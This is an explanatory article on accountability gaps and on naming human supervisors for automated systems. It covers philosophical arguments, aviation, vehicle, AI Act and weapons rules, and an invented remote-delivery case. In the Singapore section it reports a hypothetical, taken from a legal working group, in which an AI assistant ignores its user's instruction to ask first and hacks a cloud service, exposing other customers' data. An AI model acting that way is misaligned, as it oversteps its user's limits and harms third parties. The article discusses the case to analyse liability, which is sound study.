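# Naming a human supervisor to answer for an automated system

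## The accountability gap and the idea of naming a supervisor

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no one can properly be called on to explain it, take the blame for it or pay for it. Philosophers, who mostly call this a "responsibility gap", have discussed it since the early 2000s in connection with machines that learn and act without direct human control. It also comes up with supervised automation, in which a system acts by itself while a human monitors it, ready to step in when it fails. One remedy is a named supervisor, a person whom a law, contract or company policy names as responsible for the system's conduct before any harm occurs. Whether the remedy works depends a good deal on which of several meanings "responsible" has.

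### A delivery vehicle and a name on a form

An invented case helps to distinguish the meanings. A grocery company runs driverless delivery vehicles in a city, and Nell Parry monitors six at once from a remote control room. The vehicles steer and brake themselves, but when the software encounters a situation it cannot handle, an alert appears and Parry can stop the vehicle or give it instructions. While she is freeing vehicle two, which has stopped across the entrance to a fire station, a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked lorry in front of vehicle five. An alert for vehicle five appears about two seconds before the impact. The vehicle brakes late and hits the pedestrian, whose leg is broken.

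Before the service began, the company filed a form with the city's transport department, which approved the route. The form lists Parry as the responsible supervisor on that shift. She did not build the software or decide to use it. Another firm, the provider, built it, and the grocery company is the deployer. The grocery company's operations manager chose the route and gave each supervisor six vehicles. A director above the manager answers for the safety of all the company's deliveries.

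Who is responsible for the broken leg depends on what "responsible" means. In 1968 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses of the word: role, cause, capacity and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci revised the list with automation in mind in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Five senses are useful for Parry's case.

Anything that contributed to the injury is causally responsible for it, including the late braking, the parked lorry and perhaps Parry's failure to press stop. Causal responsibility does not imply criticism. A role duty is what a job requires of someone, whether or not anything goes wrong. Parry's is to watch the screens and act on alerts.

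Answerability is an obligation to explain a harm to the people it affected and to respond to them. The pedestrian can ask what happened without accusing anyone. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a strict form of it for people who deploy AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Such a person must answer even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the delivery case, that reason applies to the operations manager at least as much as to Parry, who chose neither the route nor the number of vehicles.

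Blameworthiness also requires a fault with no justification or excuse. Parry would be blameworthy if she had been watching a film, but she was clearing the entrance to a fire station, which looks like a good excuse. Liability is exposure to a legal consequence such as damages, a fine or punishment. Liability and moral accountability can each exist without the other, as Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The company might owe the pedestrian damages even if no employee did anything wrong, while a supervisor who watched films through an uneventful shift would deserve criticism but owe nothing.

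A form can give Parry a duty that comes with her role and, if the law backs it, legal liability, but it cannot make her a cause of the injury. Whether it can make her a fair target for blame is disputed.

### The control and epistemic conditions

Blame traditionally has two conditions, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that a person had control over the decision or action, and the epistemic condition requires that she understood what she was doing and its likely consequences. She is not excused if she lost control through her own recklessness or was ignorant through her own negligence. For example, a supervisor who muted the alerts cannot excuse herself by saying she never heard one.

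The conditions are more demanding for some kinds of fault than for others. For intentional wrongdoing, *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) takes control to mean a free and voluntary choice, and the epistemic condition requires actual knowledge of the facts. For negligence, control means only having caused the damage, and the epistemic condition is that the person should have understood and avoided what was reasonably foreseeable. Parry plainly did not commit intentional wrongdoing, because she made no choice about the pedestrian. Whether she was negligent is harder to decide. She could foresee that attending to vehicle two would leave five others unwatched, but so could whoever gave her six vehicles, and she could have avoided it only by leaving the fire station blocked.

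A human who has the final say may still not fully meet both conditions. Habli and colleagues use the example of the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, in four-hour windows. A doctor controls whether to follow each recommendation, but she cannot change how the software reaches it and often cannot find out. She can work out the treatment herself, in which case the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which weakens both conditions. Parry is in a worse position than the doctor because the vehicle acts without waiting for her approval, although she may interrupt it.

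### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual marks the boundary, because it tells the user what the device will do and so hands control over to him. Learning machines upset this division of labour:

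1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Its operator cannot do so either.
4. Some of the machine's harms will therefore have nobody behind them who satisfies premise 1.
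5. Society must give up such machines or face harms of this kind, and giving them up is not a realistic option.

One of Matthias's examples is close to Parry's situation. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible, and in fact nobody does; society absorbs the loss. Delay and poor visibility are enough to take away the technician's control, even though the vehicle does not learn.

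Premise 2 shows less than it seems to, because the company can estimate how often its delivery vehicles will fail even though nobody can predict at which junction one will. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. That seems right for the person at the screen, but not for the person who decides to deploy, since she can be at fault without a guarantee against errors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knew well that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour.

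Matthias also considers naming a supervisor, in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. A human expert would verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. His objection holds for a rural clinic but not for the grocery company, which still saves money when one supervisor replaces six drivers. However, those savings come from spreading Parry's attention across six vehicles, which also puts her control in doubt.

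Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks a narrower question with higher stakes. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Whom should the court try? The argument goes by elimination:

1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
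2. A fully autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and neither its programming nor its orders determine the choice.
3. The programmers are not responsible, provided that they were not negligent, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
4. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the orders did not settle what the weapon would attack.
5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
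6. Nobody is left, so it is unethical to deploy the weapon.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Armed forces already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, on the ground that whoever gives the order to fire accepts the risk. Sparrow answers that a weapon that selects targets is more than an inaccurate shell. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but cannot properly be punished. This answer may not apply widely, because it assumes a strong kind of autonomy in which the weapon has something like reasons of its own, and a delivery vehicle that brakes late is much more like the shell. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, disputes the premise even for weapons, arguing that responsibility can be assigned through the military chain of command.

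Sparrow grants that human approval of each attack would solve the problem in the short to medium term. He expects this remedy to become less effective, since combat is getting too fast for human decisions and the radio link to an overseer is an obvious target. He also concedes that assigning responsibility to the commanding officer is possible, and perhaps the only solution available, but he objects that it is unfair because it risks punishing the officer for things the officer could not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that an officer's agreement in advance could meet this objection.

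Some philosophers deny that such a gap would be a problem. Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are tolerable. But they object that nobody yet knows what precautions are reasonable for these systems, and that leaving engineers to decide lets one profession with a stake in the answer settle a moral question.

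### Four gaps and what would close them

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four things that can be missing, and that each has its own causes. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps before machine learning existed. The remedy Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose is meaningful human control, which requires both "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. Tracing means that, for the system's actions, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do, and both understands and can fulfil her own role as someone others may hold to account. The table applies this standard to each gap.

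| Gap | What is missing | What would count as closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can legitimately blame for an avoidable harm | At least one person had the knowledge, skill and motivation to prevent the harm, so that blame for failing is fair |
| Moral accountability | Someone able to explain the reasons behind what happened | The people who use the system understand how it works and what part they play in its decisions |
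| Public accountability | A public body that can explain and justify its conduct to a forum with the power to question and judge | Officials themselves, and not only contractors and IT experts, can give the explanation and are willing to |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Designers, managers and users know their duties and have the means and motivation to carry them out |

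Putting Parry's name on the form does not close the culpability gap, because it does not give her the time or skill she lacked. It also does little for moral accountability if all she can tell the pedestrian is that an alert appeared. A name may help somewhat more with public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe citizens who cannot find out whom to turn to when several organisations have each contributed a little to an error, and a name on a public form at least gives them a place to start. They would still need a record of events. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified auditing of systems made up of several AI agents, treats such evidence as a precondition for closing the culpability and public accountability gaps.

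Naming a supervisor is most likely to help with active responsibility, because it is the only one of the four that is forward-looking. Someone who knows she will have to answer for the vehicles has a reason to complain about the ratio before anyone gets hurt. This works only if she knows she is answerable. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists practitioners' unawareness of standards that formally applied to them among the conditions that prevent accountability for AI.

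### Whose name goes on the form

So far the person named has been Parry, but it could have been someone else. Much of the disagreement about naming comes from people having different candidates in mind.

The operator at the screen is the only person who could have stopped vehicle five that afternoon, but she has the least say over the conditions of her work. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators may keep formal responsibility for a system while losing the practical conditions for interrupting it. Longo adds that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has explicitly assigned accountability by role. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone".

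The manager or commander who decided to deploy could not have stopped vehicle five, but she controlled the route and the staffing and could have asked for the failure rates. Sparrow's commanding officer is an example, as is the car company manager whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold culpable.

Another candidate is the executive who answers for a whole function, here the director of delivery safety. She may never have heard of the route. She will rarely be to blame for the particular injury, but she might be answerable and liable for it, and she can change budgets and stop the service.

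Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that a harm is attributable both to the people on the ground who delegate a task to the system and to those who designed and approved it for that task, even if none of them foresaw the harm. Whether they are also blameworthy depends on whether they were negligent and whether the purpose justified the risk. Parry is hard to place in this scheme because it was her employer who delegated the task to the vehicles and then told her to watch them.

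In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads that were not yet safe, and the state's authorities had permitted the tests to attract technology companies. They argue that both Uber and the authorities bear some culpability and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

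There are four competing views on naming a supervisor. Some philosophers argue that a person who accepts responsibility in advance can close the accountability gap. Others defend naming on practical grounds, arguing that a supervisor with something at stake will make the system safer. Critics reply that naming only provides someone to blame, and a fourth group would hold organisations accountable instead of individuals. These groups disagree on three factual questions: how much control supervisors have, whether accountability improves their work, and who gets blamed after an accident.

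## What the law asks of a named supervisor

Rules on aviation, road traffic, artificial intelligence and weapons already designate people to supervise automated systems. A designation can assign oversight, the task of watching a system, ideally with the powers and information it requires. It can also assign liability for harm the system causes. The grocery company's form gives Parry a task but does not settle who pays for the pedestrian's broken leg. Lawmakers who have written similar designations into statute have answered that question in different ways.

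### The pilot in command

Few supervisors have as much legal power as the captain of an aircraft, and her powers and duties stay the same when she switches on the autopilot. Section 91.3 of eCFR's *Title 14*, the US government's online edition of its aviation regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and she must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report only if it asks for one. She decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and she must end the flight if a mechanical, electrical or structural fault makes it unsafe. Another section requires her to learn all the available information about a flight before it begins.

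A pilot is liable mostly for carelessness. The rules forbid anyone to operate an aircraft in a careless or reckless way that endangers other people or their property, and the FAA can fine a pilot or suspend her licence for it. An airline captain shares responsibility with her employer. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) give her full control over the crew during the flight but make the airline responsible for "operational control", meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending flights. The captain and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The airline makes some technical judgements, such as which portable electronic devices passengers can safely use on board.

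When a pilot reports a safety problem to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, the FAA will not use the report to take action against her unless it concerns an accident or a criminal offence. This encourages pilots to describe near misses, but it would not protect a captain whose aircraft had injured someone.

Parry's position is closer to that of a drone pilot. The US rules for small drones give the remote pilot the same responsibility and final authority, but they forbid her to pilot more than one drone at a time without an FAA waiver. Parry would need such a waiver to watch six of the grocery company's vehicles if they were drones.

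### Driverless vehicles in Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let driverless vehicles operate in areas that the authorities have approved. The government noted in the bill that EU law on vehicle approval always assumed that somebody was driving. The amended Act replaced the driver with a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, not a company, and be able to deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it.

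Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a broken-down lorry blocks its lane beside a solid white line, it must propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it. She approves the manoeuvre if it is safe. She must deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that she needs to, and contact any passengers if it stops by itself.

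The Act also sets requirements for the vehicle. It must be able to drive without the supervisor's constant monitoring, signal her early enough for her to respond, maintain a stable radio link, and reject any instruction from her that would endanger someone. These requirements come close to building the control and epistemic conditions into the vehicle, since a supervisor who never received a usable signal had hardly any duty to breach.

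Liability falls mainly on the vehicle's keeper, usually the business that runs it. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. If the vehicle injures a person, the keeper owes damages whether or not anyone was at fault. The supervisor is liable only for her own fault, and the victim has to prove it. German law is stricter with an ordinary driver, whose fault it presumes until the driver disproves it. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor. A supervisor who failed to respond to a signal through inattention could still be prosecuted for negligently causing injury.

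### The user-in-charge and the licensed operator in Britain

Britain has gone further in protecting the human. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, so she has not broken the law if it runs a red light while she is reading.

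The immunity has limits. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", a warning that she must take over within a set time, and once that time runs out she is answerable for the driving again. The warning must be perceptible to her and give her enough time to prepare. She also keeps the driver's duties that don't involve steering or braking, such as insuring the vehicle and making sure that children wear seat belts. Because she may not know that the authorities have suspended or withdrawn the vehicle's authorisation, section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* preserves her immunity as long as she was relying on the authorisation as it stood before.

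Under the Act, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. This is typically the manufacturer or software developer. The law firm SHMA notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that the entity's identity goes on a published register. Compensation is handled separately, under an earlier Act of 2018. The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* that this earlier Act gives insurers a central part in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Victims do not have to wait for a court to decide whether the user, the manufacturer or the software was at fault.

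Vehicles that travel with no user-in-charge, such as empty delivery vehicles, need a licensed operator as well. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The operator will normally be an organisation. Its staff who monitor the vehicles remotely have no status of their own under the Act, whereas German law makes the equivalent person the technical supervisor.

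Under the Act, the authorities can require any of these companies to nominate someone to be responsible for the safety information it supplies, and that person may face prosecution if the information is false or incomplete. The role is more like that of a senior manager under the UK's finance regime than like Parry's job, because the nominee can check the information in an office beforehand.

Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. This matters for remote supervision because needing someone to stay ready to brake is evidence that the vehicle is not driving itself. The rule stops a company from putting an unreliable vehicle on the road, calling it self-driving and relying on an employee to catch its mistakes. How the rule will work in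 practice is uncertain, because much of the scheme depends on regulations still to come. Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for implementation.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility similarly for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use to hire and banks use to judge creditworthiness. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. For remote biometric identification, which matches faces or other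 bodily features at a distance, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It does not make those people liable for the system. The deployer must still meet its other duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and suspending its use if it presents a serious risk. A deployer that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no penalty for an employee who oversees the system badly.

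Suppose a bank deploys a system that scores loan applications and names a junior clerk to oversee it. The clerk has had no training and may not overrule a score without permission from a manager, who is rarely available. By appointing her, the bank breaches Article 26(2), because she lacks competence and authority. It would be in breach even if every score were correct. If the clerk had proper training and real authority but approved every score without looking, the bank might discipline her, and national law might make her liable for negligence in some cases. Those consequences would come from outside the Act, and the bank would still owe its own duties.

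Most of these rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will not directly govern ordinary road vehicles, because the AI Act leaves those to EU legislation on vehicle approval, so the grocery company could not rely on Article 26(2) to define Parry's job.

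### Commanders and operators of autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate such a weapon. It does not specify what levels are appropriate or require a human to approve each attack.

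Most of the directive's practical requirements concern what an operator can see and do. The controls must make sense to trained operators, show the system's status clearly, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend, or else break off or request further input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, although the directive exempts some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

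The people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct it or operate it must all act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive creates no separate offence and no immunity. An officer who broke these rules would face consequences under military law, and her superiors might as well. The directive partly answers Sparrow's question about whom a court should try, since it identifies several people with duties before an attack, but it does not answer his objection that punishing the commander may be unfair.

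### Who owns an AI agent

A business may run hundreds of AI agents that send messages, change databases and make payments, which raises the question of naming a supervisor in ordinary offices. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addressed this in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it revised in May and June. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the first version as guidance for organisations in its January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

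IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that the organisation can verify and track, and that this identity be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This is weaker than requiring every agent to have a human owner. A department has no single person whom an injured customer could question, and another agent cannot answer for anything, so an organisation that wants a named human would have to trace the chain of responsibility up to a person.

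The framework holds organisations and the people who oversee agents accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the policies and report faults. PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, supplied an example. The firm uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" decides whether the application suits its purpose and ensures human oversight. The technical team monitors the agents. Subject specialists check and approve each draft, which the owner does not read.

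Several of IMDA's recommendations concern the supervisor's powers. An agent should need approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as deleting data or making payments. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. A user should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than her own. If the supervisor cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also suggests recording how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may mean that a reviewer is approving everything without reading it, or that the agent is good, so an employer would need to test the reviewer with known errors before drawing a conclusion.

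The framework leaves legal liability open. IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, reports the views of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. The group considered only civil liability and made no recommendations. In judging negligence, it started from what each party controls. The developer of the underlying model controls training, the provider controls the agent's design, and the user controls the instructions and any approvals.

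The group tested this on an invented case. Alice uses an assistant supplied by a company and tells it to ask before taking any high-impact action. At midnight it tries to book her a place in a popular class, but the cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The assistant works out that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the service and exposes other customers' data. Under the company's terms of use, users remain responsible for the assistant's actions, so the contract in effect names Alice as the supervisor.

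Naming Alice in the contract may have little legal effect. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it, so the cloud service and its customers can still sue the company. But the disclaimer may help the company argue that it owed them no duty of care or only a narrow one. Alice had told the agent to ask permission, and members of the group doubted that the law should expect an ordinary user to monitor a general-purpose agent all the time. They also worried that businesses with more bargaining power would use such terms to shift the risk to consumers.

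An employee who reviews an agent's work is more exposed to liability than Alice. IMDA's working list of possible errors includes a user's failure to review the work when the employer requires it. It also includes inadequate training of the people who supervise agents and a deployer's failure to monitor or test the system. One missed review could therefore involve fault by both the reviewer and her employer. The group acknowledged that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster and their work more complex, and discussed reserving human approval for the more important decisions.

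### How courts have divided responsibility

The best-known rulings on automated agents do not divide responsibility between an organisation and the person who reviews its agent's work. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, GovTech Singapore's chief technology officer recounts one of them, the Air Canada case. The airline's chatbot gave a traveller, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about a discount for bereaved passengers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Nobody had checked the chatbot's answer before Moffatt read it, so the tribunal had no reviewer's responsibility to consider.

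In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The exchange argued that the trades should be undone because the other side knew they were a mistake. As IMDA explains, the majority asked whether the programmer had that knowledge when he wrote the software, and found that he did not. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the mistake. Both approaches were designed for software that follows fixed rules, and neither depended on what a human monitor saw during the trades.

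A closer precedent is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal road crash. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged drove through a junction while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The verdict shows that a court can divide blame numerically between a supervisor and a provider. It is a limited guide to Parry's case, because the driver was using his own car, had his foot on the accelerator and supervised nothing else.

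If the supervisor is an employee, a court may not need to decide what percentage of the fault was hers. In many legal systems an employer is liable to the victim for an employee's negligence at work, so the victim can recover everything from the employer without proving the employee's exact share of the fault. That share matters more when the employer disciplines the supervisor or tries to recover the money from her, and such disputes may never reach a published judgment.

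### The designations compared

| Designation | Who holds it | Powers and information | Liability | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command, US | The pilot | Final authority over the aircraft; may break flight rules in an emergency; must study flight information beforehand | Fines or loss of licence for careless or reckless operation | Safety reports to NASA, except on accidents and crimes |
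| Technical supervisor, Germany | A natural person | Can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle; must receive data and timely signals | Damages or prosecution for her own fault | The keeper's liability without fault and compulsory insurance |
| User-in-charge, UK | The person in the vehicle who could take control | Must receive a warning and time to take over | A driver's other duties, and the driving once the warning period ends | Immunity for the way the vehicle drives |
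| Operator of a vehicle without a user-in-charge, UK | A licensed operator, normally an organisation | Must be able to detect problems and respond | Sanctions for breaching the licensing rules | The self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives |
| Human overseer, EU AI Act | Competent people whom the deployer selects | Must have training, support and authority; must be able to override or stop the system | No specific penalty under the Act; national law may apply | The deployer keeps its own legal duties |
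| Commander or operator, US weapons directive | Military personnel, by role | Understandable controls and clear procedures for deactivation | Military law and the law of war | None specific to autonomous weapons |
| Party tied to an AI agent, Singapore guidance | A user, department or supervising agent | Limits on access, approval of important actions, records | None under the guidance; ordinary civil law applies | None specific |

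Two of these designations would give Parry different legal positions. In Germany she could be the technical supervisor, and the grocery company would be the keeper. The pedestrian could claim from the company's insurer without proving that anyone made a mistake. To claim from Parry personally, he would have to show that she was at fault, which looks difficult. Vehicle five alerted her only about two seconds before the impact, although German law requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor early enough for her to respond. She was also attending to vehicle two at the time, as her duties required. The company is in a weaker position because, as keeper, it had to make sure that someone could carry out the supervisor's tasks, and a court could reasonably ask whether one person could do that for six vehicles at once.

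Once the new scheme is in force in Britain, Parry could not be a user-in-charge because she is not in the vehicle. The company, or a contractor acting for it, would need an operator's licence and would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The self-driving entity, probably the provider, would answer for the late braking. Being named on the city's form would not give Parry the user-in-charge's immunity or the operator's legal role. But if the form described her job as watching the road and stopping a vehicle before it hit someone, she would be monitoring with a view to immediate intervention. The vehicles would then not be travelling autonomously under the Act, and the company would have to explain how one person could drive six vehicles at once.

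## The view that accepting responsibility can close the gap

Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat takes on an obligation she did not have before. Philosophers call the ability to create an obligation simply by communicating the intention to do so a "normative power". Some of them think people can use such a power to take responsibility for a machine, so that a person who could not have prevented a harm might still have to answer for it because she had agreed to. If they are right, naming a supervisor could close the accountability gap even where the control condition fails, provided she has accepted the position.

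### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens made the proposal in reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. They accept his reasons for not blaming the programmers or the machine, but they think he missed an option. A person of high military or political standing could accept responsibility in advance for everything the weapons do, including things nobody foresaw. They call this "blank check" responsibility because its extent is left open, but everyone knows who accepted it.

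Champagne and Tonkens argue that a signature can connect a commander to a massacre she did not order, because people often create connections by agreement. The word "chair", for example, refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way. Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating works in the same way, since a community picks someone and attaches blame to her. They think scapegoating is unjust because the choice of person is arbitrary, and that an officer's informed consent removes this arbitrariness because she vouches for the weapons when she signs.

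The officer gives up some of her freedom in exchange for prestige. Accepting blame would be a "nonnegotiable condition" of holding the office, though she could always decline to deploy the weapons. Any discomfort about taking the blame for what they might do would be a good reason to leave them in storage. If others forced her to sign, she would not be liable, but they arguably would be. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, because a general refusal might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

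Proponents support the proposal with two analogies. When a patient agrees to take part in medical research, some of the responsibility passes to her. A ship's captain takes the blame for what her officers do because this comes with the post, even if nobody can trace a causal chain from her to their actions.

The medical analogy is the weaker of the two. A patient accepts a risk to her own body, and if a known complication occurs she may lose the right to complain, but nobody thinks the complication is her fault. A commander's signature concerns risks to other people, who have signed nothing and whose complaints she cannot waive. The captain does answer for harm to others, but she also trains her officers, gives them orders and disciplines them, so people who blame her may be assuming that she ran the ship badly. If everyone agreed that she had done her job perfectly, she might still owe people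 an account of what happened on her ship, but it is much less clear that she would deserve blame.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022. They object that the blank check makes responsibility merely nominal, since it falls on whoever holds the office, regardless of what she intended or decided. They want "meaningful" moral responsibility, which falls fairly on people who played a key part in what happened. Each of them must also accept it personally, as a judgement on her own character.

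Judging a supervisor responsible for an outcome normally requires that she intended it and understood the likely consequences. These conditions are hard to meet when a weapon adapts to its surroundings, even if it has been tested. Even a very reliable drone that maps a network of tunnels will do things its operators could not predict, because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

Taddeo and Blanchard therefore ask people to accept responsibility instead of trying to assign it to them. Someone who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted. She hopes it will not, and accepts moral responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". Everyone who intentionally helps build or use the weapon has to take the gambit, and they must do so willingly. No superior may impose it, and it cannot simply come with a job. Military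 personnel can take it only if they can choose whether to use the weapon.

The proposal comes with eight recommendations for armed forces:

- Buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly, because explanations of an opaque system may be inaccurate.
- Assess how predictably each weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets.
- Make sure that those who decide on its use understand both the technology and the place where they will use it.
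- Give them full information about how the weapon was developed and bought.
- Use it only when a comparison of risks and benefits shows that it is necessary.
- Take measures against accidental deaths, such as a remote off switch.
- Set up a process for finding mistakes and compensating for them.
- Audit both the weapon and the procedures for acquiring and deploying it.

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, which they define by purpose, so a weapon meant to disable equipment counts as non-lethal even though it could kill someone by accident. With lethal weapons, they argue, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack in war, and using a weapon that selects human targets unpredictably does not respect that immunity. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy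 will attack them intentionally and under shared rules. A soldier who dies because an officer's gamble failed has not been treated according to those rules.

This reasoning does not fit the limit very well, because a non-lethal weapon or a delivery vehicle can also kill a bystander who agreed to nothing. If nobody may gamble with other people's lives, the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary machinery. If a small risk is acceptable when the purpose is not to kill, much depends on how small it has to be, which Taddeo and Blanchard leave to further research. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, also raises doubts about incentives, since armed forces may not hold the gamblers to account, or may become too cautious if they do.

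### Can a declaration make someone blameworthy?

Maximilian Kiener, another philosopher, published two objections to the blank check in 2022. He assumes that accountability gaps exist and agrees that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. But he denies that they can do this with blame:

1. Blame is a response to a fault.
2. When a weapon has caused harm, the commander who signed for it either was at fault or was not.
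3. If she was not at fault, blame does not fit her, and her signature cannot make it fit.
4. If she was at fault, blame fits her whether or not she signed.
5. Her signature therefore makes no difference to whether she deserves blame.

Kiener defends the first step, which is the crucial one, by going through the main theories of blame. Some philosophers think blame is a negative moral judgement, and others think it consists of anger or resentment. T.M. Scanlon thinks it involves changing one's relationship with a person, for example by no longer considering her a friend. On each theory, blame makes sense only if the person blamed has done something wrong, because otherwise nothing would distinguish it from sadness or disappointment. Kiener compares blame to hatred, which does not become fitting just because somebody has declared herself worthy of it.

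Kiener also cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Blaming the driver would be a mistake, even if he had announced that morning that he would take the blame for any accident. Kiener extends the argument to punishment, since a criminal conviction normally condemns the offender for a wrong.

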